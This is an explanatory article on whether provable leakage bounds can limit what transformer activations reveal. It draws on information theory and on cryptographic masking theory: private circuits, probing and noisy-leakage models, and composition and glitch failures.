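# Can provable leakage bounds limit what neural activations reveal?

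## What are activations, and what does it mean for them to leak?

A neural network computes very many intermediate values, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Most users never see them, but the people who run the model can, and so can an auditor with access to it or an intruder on the server. Any of them may be able to use the activations to infer things that the output alone would not reveal, such as the text of the prompt or whether a certain document was in the training data. A leakage bound is a proven upper limit on how well such inference can work.

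Cryptographers have had provable leakage bounds for electronic circuits since 2003, when Ishai, Sahai and Wagner showed in *Private Circuits* how to rebuild any circuit so that an attacker who reads a limited number of its internal values learns nothing about the data inside. Trained neural networks have no such guarantee, and whether they could have one depends a good deal on who the attacker is and what counts as learning something. Cryptography and machine learning both have precise terms for these ideas, but some of the terms conflict.

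### From prompt to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, describe the computation as a running sum. The software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention module carries information between token positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was there before. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and writing h for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

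h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its contents are what they most often study as "the activations". The attention modules and MLPs also have internal values of their own.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The smaller has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 43 layers, and the larger has 7,168 at each of its 61 layers. Multiplying these gives about 437,000 numbers per token for the larger model, or about 437 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens. The true count is higher because DeepSeek widened the residual stream to hold several vectors of that length side by side.

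For fixed weights (the numbers set by training) and a fixed prompt, all of this is deterministic. A chatbot can still give different answers to the same question, and the obvious source of this variation is sampling. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws a token at random using those probabilities. The drawn token joins the text and affects later activations, but the text so far still determines those activations.

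A little variation remains when engineers switch sampling off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of it to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order can change the sum. The company found no randomness when the group of requests was fixed. A thousand repetitions of the same matrix multiplication gave identical bits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes similar rounding differences between types of graphics chip. Engineers treat all this variation as a nuisance and can remove much of it. *DeepSeek-V4*, for instance, describes routines that give identical bits for a token wherever it sits in a group.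 Rounding shouldn't be counted as protection, because the differences are usually tiny and nobody designed them to hide anything.

### Wires, and two things called a probe

Ishai and colleagues treat a circuit as gates joined by wires that each carry one bit from one gate to the next. The closest counterpart in a neural network is a single coordinate of an activation vector, which also carries one intermediate value to the next step of a computation, although that value is a number of perhaps 16 bits.

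Both fields also use the word "probe", but with different meanings. In cryptography, a probe is a reading of one wire. The word comes from attacks on smartcards, in which the attacker puts a metal needle on a wire inside the chip and reads the value passing through it. In interpretability research, a probe is a classifier trained on activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the simplest version, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives a general definition. A researcher collects a trained model's activations at some layer on many inputs, labels each input with a property, and trains a separate classifier to predict the property from the activations. In Belinkov's example, the original model judges the sentiment of a text and the classifier predicts parts of speech.

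A wire probe only reads a single value, whereas a trained probe usually takes in the whole vector and infers something from it. A proof that covers an attacker with five wire probes therefore gives no protection against a linear classifier that reads 4,096 coordinates at once.

A trained probe's failure doesn't establish a leakage bound either. If a probe predicts a property with 80% accuracy on fresh examples, some observer can do at least that well. If it does no better than chance, a larger classifier or one trained on more data might still succeed. The probe's score therefore gives a lower bound on leakage, while limiting what activations reveal requires an upper bound.

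### Measuring a leak

Let S be the secret, such as whether a prompt mentions an illness, A the activations that the observer reads, and Ŝ the observer's guess at S. Because the network is deterministic, the probabilities come from the mix of prompts that people send or, when the secret concerns training data, from the choice of data and the random steps of training. A leakage bound therefore holds for a stated distribution of inputs and can fail for another.

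The ideal is statistical independence, which means that A has the same distribution whatever the value of S. An observer who sees A then learns nothing about S and can guess it no better than before. Secret sharing achieves this by splitting a value into random pieces, so that any incomplete set of pieces is independent of the value. When the activations are not independent of S, we need a measure of how far they are from independence.

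For a yes/no secret the natural measure is advantage. Let P be the distribution of activations over inputs where the answer is yes, and Q the distribution where it is no. An observer's test is some rule for sorting activations into yes and no, and its advantage is the gap between its rate of yes verdicts under P and under Q. The largest gap that any rule can reach is the total variation distance,

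TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where E ranges over all sets of possible activations. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, nobody can guess right with probability above (1 + TV)/2, a standard fact that *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) sets out in an appendix. A distance of 0 leaves the observer at 50%, and a distance of 1 makes success possible every time.

Mutual information also handles secrets with many possible values. It builds on entropy, H(S), the average uncertainty about S in bits: 1 bit for a balanced yes/no question, 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 equally likely options. If H(S | A) is the average uncertainty left after the observer has seen A, then

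I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A).

It is zero exactly when S and A are independent. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) states two theorems that make this quantity useful.

By the data processing inequality, no amount of work on the activations can create information about the secret that they did not already hold. Provided that the guess depends on the secret only through A,

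I(S; Ŝ) ≤ I(S; A).

This is why a bound can cover decoders that nobody has built yet. The same reasoning applies inside the network. Each layer's activations, over all token positions together, are a function of the previous layer's, so the total information about S cannot increase with depth. Alain and Bengio observed that linear classifiers separate the classes increasingly well in deeper layers, which is possible because a layer can rearrange existing information into a form that a simple classifier can use. The amount of information in the activations is therefore a separate quantity from how easily a given observer can extract it.

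Fano's inequality turns information into an error rate. Let e be the probability that the guess is wrong and M the number of possible secrets. Someone who knows the guess can resolve the remaining uncertainty in two steps: learn whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, learn which of the other M − 1 values is the true one. Hence

H(S | Ŝ) ≤ H₂(e) + e · log₂(M − 1),

where H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. If all M values are equally likely, a slightly looser and more convenient form follows:

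e ≥ 1 − (I(S; A) + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 candidates and 1 bit of leakage, the observer is wrong at least 80% of the time. With only two candidates, however, the convenient form is vacuous, since the right-hand side comes to −I(S; A) and no error rate is below zero anyway. This is an easy slip to make. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, print essentially this form for a yes/no label. Their conclusion, that a low error rate implies substantial mutual information, is correct, but it needs the full inequality, which for a balanced yes/no secret becomes

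H₂(e) ≥ 1 − I(S; A).

Suppose the activations carry 0.01 bit about such a secret. Then H₂(e) must be at least 0.99, so e is at least 0.441. An observer using any method is therefore right at most 55.9% of the time, an advantage of about 0.12. This bound cannot be lowered, because a single bit that agrees with the secret 55.9% of the time carries about 0.01 bit of information about it.

The limit on accuracy falls slowly as the mutual information shrinks. The advantage is at most about 1.18 times the square root of the mutual information, so cutting the information a hundredfold lowers the bound on advantage only tenfold. The limit on accuracy is about 68% at 0.1 bit and still 50.6% at 0.0001 bit.

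A figure of 0.01 bit can also mislead because it is an average. A system that reveals the secret completely for one user in a hundred, and nothing for the other ninety-nine, leaks 0.01 bit too. An observer's overall accuracy there is only 50.5%, even though one user is fully exposed. Leaks also accumulate. Scarlett and Cevher show that if an observer sees many activations that bear on the same secret and are otherwise independent, the total leakage is at most the sum of the separate amounts. For a hundred prompts from one person at 0.01 bit each, that sum is one bit, which is the most a yes/no secret can contain, so the bound no longer rules out full disclosure.

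### Which observers a promise covers

Some promises limit how much the observer sees. Ishai and colleagues let their attacker read any t wires within one clock cycle, because probing needles are expensive and a probing station with five needles costs much more than a station with one. They would have preferred to defend against an attacker who sees every wire, but no general defence against such an attacker is possible. With the limit in place, their basic construction works however much computing power the attacker has. The value of t matters a great deal, because two wires together can completely reveal something that neither reveals alone.

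One can instead let the observer see everything in question and restrict what they can compute. Most encryption works this way. An encrypted message may determine its contents entirely, so that the mutual information is as high as possible, and still be useless to anyone without the key because decrypting it would take too long. *Advantage* can also be defined for observers restricted in this way. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification*, a work on cryptography, defines the advantage of a class of algorithms as the best that any member achieves, and *Distributional Generalization* (2020), on machine learning, does the same for a family of tests. Cryptographers usually take the class of all efficient algorithms. In work on activations the class is often far smaller, such as all linear classifiers, and an observer can get around the restriction by training a model outside the class.

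The remaining kind of promise covers all observers, including those who see every coordinate of the activations and have unlimited computing power. An upper bound on total variation distance or on I(S; A) provides this promise. The same bound then holds for observers who see less of the activations or compute less, but neither of the weaker promises implies this one.

### What people want to hide, and from whom

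One use is unlearning, in which a developer is asked to remove someone's data from a model and adjusts the existing weights because they can't afford to retrain a large model from the start. In Goel and colleagues' set-up, the secret is whether a given text was in the data the model should forget. The observer is an auditor who works for the model's deployer and trains a linear probe on the residual stream at each layer. A hostile observer might want the deleted text itself.

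Concealing a feature is a different problem because the developer may share the activations deliberately. Suppose a clinic passes the activations of patients' messages to a scheduling tool. The activations need to reveal how urgent each message is but should not reveal the patient's sex. The secret is the patient's sex, and the observer is whoever runs the tool, who can read every coordinate and train any classifier for which they can find labelled examples. If urgency and sex are correlated among the clinic's patients, the data processing inequality implies that any activations that reveal the urgency must also reveal something about the sex.

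The most demanding use of a leakage bound is to certify that activations carry nothing recoverable. The secret is then anything about the input, up to the whole prompt, and the observer is anyone who obtains the activations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) mention some ways this could happen: a leak of a server's cache of activations, a pipeline that several parties share, or a programming interface that exposes intermediate values. The owner cannot know who will end up with the activations or what methods they will have in ten years, so a certificate is worth little unless it covers all observers. Ordinary activations are a poor starting point, since Nikolaou and colleagues have already recovered exact prompts from the activations of a single layer.

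## What does a proof of probing security guarantee?

Ishai and colleagues begin by asking whether secrecy can survive an adversary who can "eavesdrop on your brain", where the brain is a chip. Most cryptographic proofs of the time treated a device as a sealed box that reveals only its result, but attackers had already picked up intermediate values from power consumption, running time, radio emissions and even the sounds of rotor cipher machines. Designers can shield a chip against such channels, but only the ones they have thought of. Engineers had also tried splitting values into random pieces without proving that this was secure, and cryptanalysts broke some of those schemes. Ishai and colleagues wanted a defence that requires the designer to predict only how much information escapes at a time, not how it escapes.

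### The observer, the encoder and the simulator

The circuits consist of ordinary gates plus gates that each produce a fresh random bit in every run. The observer chooses at most t wires before the run and then sees the exact values on them. An encoder first turns the secret input x into a randomised form. The rebuilt circuit computes on that form, and a decoder turns the result back into plain bits. The observer can probe any wire of the rebuilt circuit but none inside the encoder or the decoder, where x and the answer appear unencoded.

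Ishai and colleagues imagine the two exempt parts as small, expensive, tamper-resistant components. In the encyclopedia entry *Probing Model*, Cassiers (2023) says they should handle only public values, such as a finished ciphertext, or run when nobody can observe the leakage. Neither part may depend on the circuit being protected, because the encoder could then compute the answer itself and leave the circuit nothing to do, as Goyal, Ishai and Song point out in *Private Circuits with Quasilinear Randomness*.

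A simulator is a procedure that receives the list of probed wires, but neither the input x nor any value in the circuit, and outputs made-up readings. The circuit is t-private if there is a simulator whose readings have exactly the same distribution as the real ones for every input and every choice of at most t wires. Since the simulator's output cannot depend on x, the distribution of the real readings cannot either. The total variation distance between the distributions of readings for any two inputs is therefore 0, and so is the mutual information between input and readings.

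Ishai and colleagues also define two weaker grades, in which the made-up readings differ from the real ones by a negligible amount or differ in ways that no efficient test can detect. Their main theorem is about the perfect grade.

### Computing on shares

The encoder uses secret sharing to split a bit x into three shares. It draws two random bits as the first two shares and computes the third so that the XOR of all three is x. The XOR of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. Any two of the shares are independent fair coin tosses, whatever x is. Someone who reads 0 and 1 on two of the wires can work out that the third share is the opposite of x, but cannot tell whether x is 0 or 1.

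The rebuilt circuit replaces each wire of the original with a bundle of wires, one per share, and never puts the shares back together. NOT and XOR gates are easy to rebuild. For a NOT gate, the circuit flips one share, which flips the XOR of all of them. For an XOR gate, it XORs the first share of a with the first share of b, the second with the second, and so on, so no wire depends on two shares of the same value.

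AND gates cause nearly all the difficulty and cost. An AND gate multiplies two bits, and with three shares each the product expands to

a·b = (a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ a₃)·(b₁ ⊕ b₂ ⊕ b₃),

which is the XOR of nine products aᵢbⱼ. The gate has to distribute these over three output shares c₁, c₂ and c₃. Suppose a designer simply sets c₁ = a₁b₁, gives c₂ the three further products that involve only shares 1 and 2, and gives c₃ the remaining five. The XOR of the outputs is correct. But c₃ now equals 1 with probability 3/4 if a and b are both 1, and with probability 1/4 otherwise, so an observer with a single wire probe gains an advantage of 1/2 in guessing the result.

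Ishai and colleagues add random bits to prevent this. For t = 1 the gate draws three of them, z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃, and computes a partner for each, working through the brackets first:

z₂₁ = (z₁₂ ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁
z₃₁ = (z₁₃ ⊕ a₁b₃) ⊕ a₃b₁
z₃₂ = (z₂₃ ⊕ a₂b₃) ⊕ a₃b₂

The output shares are

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z₁₂ ⊕ z₁₃
c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ z₂₁ ⊕ z₂₃
c₃ = a₃b₃ ⊕ z₃₁ ⊕ z₃₂

Each random bit enters the total twice, once directly and once through its partner, so it cancels and only the nine products remain. For example, let a = 1 with shares (1, 1, 1), b = 1 with shares (0, 1, 0), and let the random bits z₁₂, z₁₃ and z₂₃ be 1, 0 and 1. Then z₂₁, z₃₁ and z₃₂ are all 0, and the output shares are (1, 0, 0). Their XOR is 1, which equals ab.

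The gate contains thirty values that an observer could read. Six are input shares and three are random bits, all of them fair coin tosses. Nine are products of one share of a and one share of b. If a and b have separate random shares, each product is 1 with probability 1/4 whatever a and b are. The other twelve are the partial and complete sums in the formulas above. Each includes at least one random bit that nothing else in the same sum cancels, so the sum is also a fair coin toss. A simulator can therefore reproduce any single probe by tossing one coin or, for a product, by tossing two and multiplying the results.

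### The proof for any t, and the cost

For larger t, the construction uses 2t + 1 shares and the same formulas, with a random bit for every pair of share numbers. In the proof, the simulator lists the share numbers it needs to produce the value on each probed wire. A wire that carries aᵢbⱼ, or that product plus a random bit, needs two numbers, i and j. All other wires need only one. After t probes, the list has at most 2t numbers, so at least one share of every value is missing from it. The simulator can then pick a random bit for each share on the list and compute the readings from those bits.

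The partner bits zᵢⱼ and zⱼᵢ depend on two share numbers, i and j, but the simulator may have only one of them. Suppose i is on the list and j is not. Then no probed wire uses zⱼᵢ, and without zⱼᵢ, zᵢⱼ is indistinguishable from a fresh random bit, so the simulator picks it at random. The same list works for the whole circuit because output share i of one gate is input share i of the next, so the simulator can move from gate to gate without needing a number that is not on the list.

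Using even one share fewer than 2t + 1 can break security. Suppose a circuit feeds the same shared value a into both inputs of an AND gate and uses only 2t shares. An observer can then read the t products a₁a₂, a₃a₄ and so on. If they are all 1, every share is 1, and the XOR of an even number of ones is 0, so the observer knows that a = 0. When t = 1 and a = 0, this happens half the time.

An AND gate with 2t + 1 shares needs (2t + 1)² products, t(2t + 1) random bits and 4t(2t + 1) XORs. For t = 10, that is 21 shares, 441 products, 210 random bits and 840 XORs, or 1,491 gates in place of one. A circuit of n gates grows to O(nt²) gates, which is at most proportional to n times the square of t. The circuit's depth, which determines the delay, grows only with the logarithm of t. Ishai and colleagues considered cipher circuits of 1,000 to 10,000 gates. If all 10,000 were AND gates, protection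 against ten probes would take about 15 million gates. The researchers said they did not know how practical this would be.

### Devices that keep a secret

A smartcard uses the same key many times, so the key needs protection across many runs. In the stateful version of the model, the key is stored in memory, and the inputs and outputs are public. The observer can choose the inputs and move the t probes between runs based on earlier readings. The probes stay fixed during a run because values cross the chip faster than anyone can move a probe.

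Each run must write the key back to memory in new shares made with fresh randomness. If the memory kept the same three shares of a key bit, an observer with one probe could read a different share in each of three runs and then work out the bit. The masked AND gate already produces new shares, since its random bits make the output shares independent of the input shares as long as the observer lacks one output share. A value that passes through no AND gate can be given new shares by using it as both inputs to one.

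A stateful circuit needs extra protection because the observer can move the probes between runs. The observer can read t shares as they enter the memory at the end of one run and t others as they leave it at the start of the next, for 2t readings of the same set of shares. Ishai and colleagues therefore build the circuit as if the observer had 2t probes, which requires 4t + 1 shares with the basic gate, or 41 for t = 10.

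The random bits need not all come from a physical source. Ishai and colleagues also describe a deterministic generator that withstands t probes. It stores 2t + 1 random seeds, runs a separate copy of an ordinary pseudorandom generator on each, and XORs the results to produce both the new seeds and the bits the circuit needs. The generator is secure only against observers with limited computing power, and someone must still choose the first seeds at random and in secret.

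### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Doubling the number of shares makes a masked program roughly four times slower, according to Coron, Prouff and colleagues in *Higher-Order Side Channel Security and Mask Refreshing*. Engineers therefore wanted to use only t + 1 shares, the fewest that can hide anything from t probes. This works for a single AND gate whose inputs have separate random shares. In *Masking Security Proofs*, Belaïd counts 27 intermediate values in the three-share gate, excluding the random bits. None of their 351 pairs reveals anything about a or b. For example, a₁b₁ ⊕ z₁₂ is 1 half the time and a₃b₁ is 1 a quarter of the time, and the two are independent of each other for all values of a and b. Leaks appear only with a third probe, when 1,297 of the 2,925 possible triples depend on the inputs. Computer programs can check small circuits this way.

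Security can fail when a gate multiplies a value by something computed from the same value. The nonlinear step of the AES cipher includes such products, for example x times x². In 2010 Matthieu Rivain and Emmanuel Prouff published a masked AES with t + 1 shares. They knew that related inputs were a danger, so they refreshed the shares of one factor before such a product by adding new random values. Their refreshing step and multiplication each withstand t probes, but Coron and colleagues, including Rivain and Prouff, later showed that the combination can fail with about half as many (t/2 + 1 when t is even).

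The flaw is easiest to see with bits, because squaring a bit doesn't change it, and with three shares, which should withstand two probes. The refreshing step adds a random bit r₂ to shares 1 and 2, and then another, r₃, to shares 1 and 3. After the first addition, one wire carries x₁ ⊕ r₂. The multiplication then computes the product of the refreshed second share and the original third share, (x₂ ⊕ r₂)·x₃. An observer who probes these two wires sees a product of 1 a quarter of the time. In that case x₂ ⊕ r₂ and x₃ are both 1, so r₂ equals x₂ ⊕ x₃, and the first wire carries x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃, which is x.

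With the bytes of real AES, the leak is smaller and harder to exploit. Coron and colleagues simulated two standard attacks on the flaw with up to a million measurements, and neither succeeded more than 20% of the time, even without measurement noise. However, they also calculated how much information the two wires carry, and found that as the noise increases, the three-share scheme comes to protect little better than a two-share one. The scheme's designers had therefore claimed more security than it had, even if nobody knew of a good attack.

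Belaïd explains in general terms why this happens. Designers usually prove that a gadget, the masked version of a gate or other small step, is non-interfering, which means that a simulator can reproduce any t readings from at most t shares of each input. Suppose one gadget computes g(a) from a, and a second gadget takes both a and g(a). If t is 2 and both probes are in the second gadget, the simulator may need two shares of a and two shares of g(a). To produce those two shares of g(a), it may need two more shares of a. Only three shares of a exist, so the simulator may need the whole secret.

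*Strong Non-Interference and Type-Directed Higher-Order Masking* (Barthe, Belaïd and colleagues, 2016) introduced a stronger property. If the observer has t₁ probes inside a gadget and t₂ on its output shares, with t₁ + t₂ no greater than t, the simulator may use only t₁ shares of each input, so probes on the output don't increase the number of input shares it needs. If the gadget for g has this property, the simulator in the example can simulate two shares of g(a) without any share of a, and needs only two shares of a altogether. A designer can therefore build a large circuit from gadgets with ordinary non-interference, inserting refreshing steps with the strong version where needed, without analysing every combination of wires in the complete circuit.

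Even the 2003 work has a gap of this kind. Ishai and colleagues remarked that their construction also withstands a number of probes in every gadget at once, because each AND gate gives its output new random shares. In *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model*, Coron and Spignoli present a gadget that gives its output new random shares but fails against an observer who probes every gadget in this way. The argument needs strong non-interference. This gap does not affect the original theorem, which allows t probes in the whole circuit.

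### Fewer shares and fewer random bits

Ishai and colleagues had already sketched a version with t + 1 shares in a footnote. A probe on a product aᵢbⱼ can add two share numbers, i and j, to the simulator's list, so t probes can add up to 2t. If the circuit instead computes (aᵢ ⊕ r)·bⱼ and r·bⱼ with a fresh random bit r, each probe adds only one. Later work showed that the original AND gate can stay as it is, because it has strong non-interference with t + 1 shares. Coron and Spignoli use it as the basis for a refreshing step. For t = 10, using the original gate means 11 shares, 121 products and 55 random bits per AND gate, plus whatever refreshing the circuit requires.

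Random bits are hard to generate on small devices, and much of the later work tries to use fewer of them. In *Private Circuits with Quasilinear Randomness*, Goyal and colleagues reduce the total for a circuit of s gates to O(t·log(ts)) bits, where the 2003 construction used O(t²) for each AND gate. Their circuit hides each value behind a combination of bits from one small common pool, instead of giving each wire its own set of shares. They conjecture that no method can do substantially better. For AES, Coron, Greuet and Zeitoun's *Side-channel Masking with Pseudo-Random Generator* (2020) reduces the true randomness needed from the 2,880 bytes of Rivain and Prouff's method to 48 at t = 2, and from 20,160 to 432 at t = 6.

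For very large t, a different approach, also from 2003, avoids the quadratic growth. The circuit hides each real value at a random position among many dummy wires, so most probes hit only dummies. The observer has a small chance of learning something, and the circuit's size grows only slightly faster than t. Coron and Spignoli simplified the method and tried it on AES, where it beats ordinary masking once t reaches about 6,000.

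### When the proof holds and the chip leaks

All these theorems describe an observer who sees one definite value for each wire probe. On a real chip, signals reach a gate at slightly different times, and the gate's output may flip back and forth before it settles. These flips, called glitches, consume an amount of power that depends on all the arriving signals, so a measurement at a single point can depend on several shares together.

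The three-share AND gate shows how bad this can be. In the proof's model, c₃ is a uniformly random bit. But if the chip computes c₃ without storing any intermediate values, the signal on that wire depends on all six input shares. In the worst case, one measurement reveals both a and b, even though the proof for t = 1 is correct.

Faust, Grosso and colleagues built such effects into the model in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults*. In their robust probing model, a probe on a wire returns every value that fed into it since the last register, a storage cell that passes on only settled values when the clock ticks. A probe can also return both the old and new values when a register is overwritten, and a probe on one wire can return the values on neighbouring wires. A circuit is secure in this model if t of these extended probes reveal nothing.

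Well-placed registers solve much of the problem. Faust and colleagues spread the AND gate over two clock cycles. In the first, the chip computes zᵢⱼ ⊕ aᵢbⱼ and zᵢⱼ ⊕ aⱼbᵢ separately for each pair and stores them. In the second, it adds the stored values to get the output shares. No stretch of logic between registers then receives more than one share of a and one share of b. They proved that this gate remains strongly non-interfering despite glitches for any number of shares. A careless layout needs much more protection. If a stretch of logic can receive up to two shares of a secret, each wire affects one neighbour, and registers reuse their space freely, the general bound of Faust and colleagues guarantees security against one extended probe only if the circuit is secure against eight ordinary probes.

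Other hardware designers had mostly relied on sound intuitions and tests at small t to deal with glitches. Moos, Moradi and colleagues examined several of these designs in *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* and found flaws in all of them once the number of shares grew. One was a multiplication whose designers had published versions for one and two probes. The obvious extension to four shares should withstand three probes. But most of its random bits cancel when the circuit adds up the terms, leaving each output share equal to aᵢ·b plus two random bits. An observer can use three probes to read an output share and those two bits, and so learn aᵢ·b. Whenever aᵢ·b is 1, b must be 1.

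Moos and colleagues confirmed on a programmable chip that such flaws show up in measurements. Some made attacks easier than the designs' claims would suggest, while others made little difference at the small values of t tested. They also found a counterexample showing that joining a glitch-resistant gate to a refreshing step with strong non-interference does not guarantee both properties, so the designer has to prove them together.

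Even with extended probes, the probing model accounts only for how many places the observer reads, not how often a value appears. Belaïd notes that an attacker who takes a hundred noisy measurements of the same value can average them and cut the noise tenfold, without changing the number of probes in the theorem. Goyal, Ishai and colleagues call the probing model a "very crude approximation of reality". Someone measuring a chip's power consumption gets a faint, noisy signal from all the wires at once, rather than exact values from t wires of their choosing.

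## What can be promised when the observer reads every wire?

A guarantee that assumes the observer reads at most t wires doesn't cover someone who measures a chip's power consumption or records a whole layer of activations. If the readings are exact, masking gives no protection, because the observer can XOR all the shares of a value to recover it.

### Why exact readings defeat every general method

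No replacement for masking would work for all devices either. Ishai and colleagues trace this to a theorem about obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that people who have its full code learn no more than they would by running it on inputs of their choice. Suppose a device stores a secret key and gives its answers unencrypted. An observer who sees every wire, including those that leave the memory, has enough information to run a copy. If this observer still learned nothing beyond inputs and outputs, the device would amount to an obfuscated program. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that some programs cannot be obfuscated. Roughly, their example contains a secret and outputs it only when the input is a program with the same behaviour. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can get the secret by feeding the program to itself, while someone who can only submit inputs has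 no suitable program to submit.

Goldwasser and Rothblum (2012) point out in *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* that even a single bit is too much if the observer may choose any efficiently computable function of the whole internal state. That function can run the program on its own code and output one bit of the result. The programs in these proofs are contrived, and particular programs may still be protectable, but a method that protects every circuit must restrict the observer somehow.

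### How shares multiply noise

Leakage can still be bounded if the observer's readings are noisy. In 1999 Suresh Chari and colleagues studied an observer who reads every share of a bit, with random noise added to each reading. They showed that the number of readings needed to recover the bit grows exponentially with the number of shares.

Suppose a secret bit has eight shares, and the observer misreads each one with probability 0.25, independently of the others. A reading is right three-quarters of the time, so its correlation with the share is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The best the observer can do is XOR the eight readings. The result is right whenever the number of misreadings is even, and the correlations multiply:

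0.5⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.004.

The observer therefore guesses the secret correctly 50.2% of the time, compared with 75% without masking. More computing power doesn't help, because of the data processing inequality.

If the device reuses a secret with new shares in each run, the observer can combine the runs. After about 65,000 runs (256 squared), a majority vote among the XORs is right 84% of the time. Each additional share quadruples the number of runs needed for the same accuracy. As with wire probes, the shares must be new in each run, because an observer with 25 readings of each of the same eight shares would get all eight right about 97% of the time.

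The misreadings must also be independent. If one disturbance flipped all eight readings together, the flips would cancel in the XOR and the observer would recover the secret exactly. In *Protecting Circuits from Computationally Bounded and Noisy Leakage* (2014), Faust, Rabin and colleagues warn that real chips may violate this condition, because some of the noise comes from the device's own activity and is correlated with the data.

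Most theorems measure noise by a number δ. Each possible value of a wire has some probability before the reading and another after it, and δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, averaged over readings. A smaller δ means more noise. For a random bit, an exact reading has δ = 0.5 and the misreadings above have δ = 0.25. Masure (2025), in *A Decade of Masking Security Proofs*, gives the general rule for d shares. If the reading of each share has noise level δ, the readings together have a noise level for the secret of at most

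2^(d−1) · δ^d.

For eight shares and δ = 0.25, this comes to 0.002. That matches the example, where the chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.502.

The bound shrinks with more shares only if δ is below 0.5. *A Decomposition Approach for Evaluating Security of Masking* (2025) shows that masking improves security whenever noise keeps δ below 1 − |H|/|G|, where G is the group in which the shares add up and H is its largest proper subgroup. For bytes combined by XOR, H has 128 of the 256 elements, so the threshold is again 0.5. A leak exactly at the threshold can defeat any number of shares. For example, an observer who always sees the first bit of each byte and nothing else has δ = 0.5 and can XOR those bits to get the first bit of the secret. If the shares are instead numbers added modulo a prime, H has only one element. The threshold then equals the δ of an exact reading, so any amount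 of noise is enough for masking to help.

### From noisy readings to wire probes

A masked bit is easier to protect in storage than during computation. In the masked AND gate with eight shares, each share enters eight products. If the observer gets a separate reading of the share each time, still with a misreading probability of 0.25, the eight readings together identify the share correctly 93% of the time. The observer's advantage in guessing the secret then rises from 0.004 to 0.30. With sixteen shares and sixteen readings of each, it would be 0.57. Adding shares without adding noise can therefore make a masked computation less secure.

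Chari and colleagues had not specified how to compute on the shares. Prouff and Rivain analysed a complete masked cipher in 2013, but their proof needed a leak-free component to refresh the shares and assumed that messages were random rather than chosen by the attacker. In *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014), Duc, Dziembowski and Faust removed both conditions by reducing noisy readings to wire probes in two steps.

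The first step uses the random probing model, in which each wire shows its exact value with probability p and otherwise shows a blank. Ishai and colleagues had introduced this model in 2003 for their construction with dummy wires. Random probes can simulate a bit that is misread with probability 0.25. If the observer sees the true bit half the time and tosses a coin whenever there is a blank, the coin is wrong half the time, so the observer ends up with the wrong bit a quarter of the time. These noisy readings therefore reveal no more than random probes with p = 0.5. Such probes reveal all eight shares with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, the same as before. Duc and colleagues prove that random probes can simulate any reading with noise level δ if p is δ times the number of values the wire can carry, which is 2 for a bit and 256 for a byte.

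The second step is to count wires. If a masked gate has ℓ wires, random probes reveal pℓ of them on average. Because the noise is independent, a standard inequality limits the chance of seeing 2pℓ or more to at most e^(−pℓ/3). If the observer sees fewer than 2pℓ wires, that is few enough for the probing theorem to apply, and its simulator can produce the readings without the secret.

### How much noise the theorems need

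Duc and colleagues allow for 7d² + 2d wires in a masked gate with d shares. Their theorem holds if

δ ≤ 1 / ((28d + 8) · |F|),

where |F| is the number of values a wire can carry. It then bounds the observer's advantage by the number of gates in the original circuit times e^(−d/12).

With eight shares, e^(−d/12) is 0.51, so the bound is vacuous for any circuit with two or more gates. A circuit of 10,000 gates needs 277 shares to bring the bound down to one in a million. If the wires carry bits, δ must then be at most 0.000064, so each reading can be right no more than 50.0064% of the time. For bytes, the limit on δ is about 0.0000005. A real device may well be safer than this suggests, because the proof is conservative at each step, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

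An exact count gives better figures for small gates. Belaïd's *Design and Analysis of Secure Cryptographic Implementations in the Random Probing Model* examines a two-share multiplication with 21 wires. No single wire defeats the simulator, but 49 of the 210 pairs and 737 of the 1,330 triples do. A program counts such sets of every size in a few milliseconds, and these counts give the probability that random probes hit a harmful set. When p is 1%, that probability is about 0.5%, compared with 3% for an unprotected multiplication, where seeing any of the three wires is harmful. When p is 10%, it is about 31% with masking and 27% without, so masking slightly increases the risk.

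Counting every set of wires is impractical for larger circuits, so researchers analyse gadgets separately and combine the results. Earlier methods treated the simulation as failed whenever a gadget's simulator needed more than t input shares, although some of those cases are harmless. In *Masked Circuit Compiler in the Cardinal Random Probing Composability Framework*, Belaïd, Normand and Rivain (2025) instead track the probability that the simulator needs each possible number of shares, which gives tighter bounds with less overhead. The noise requirement is still severe, as the evaluations of masked AES that Belaïd presents use values of p of about one in 65,000 and one in a million.

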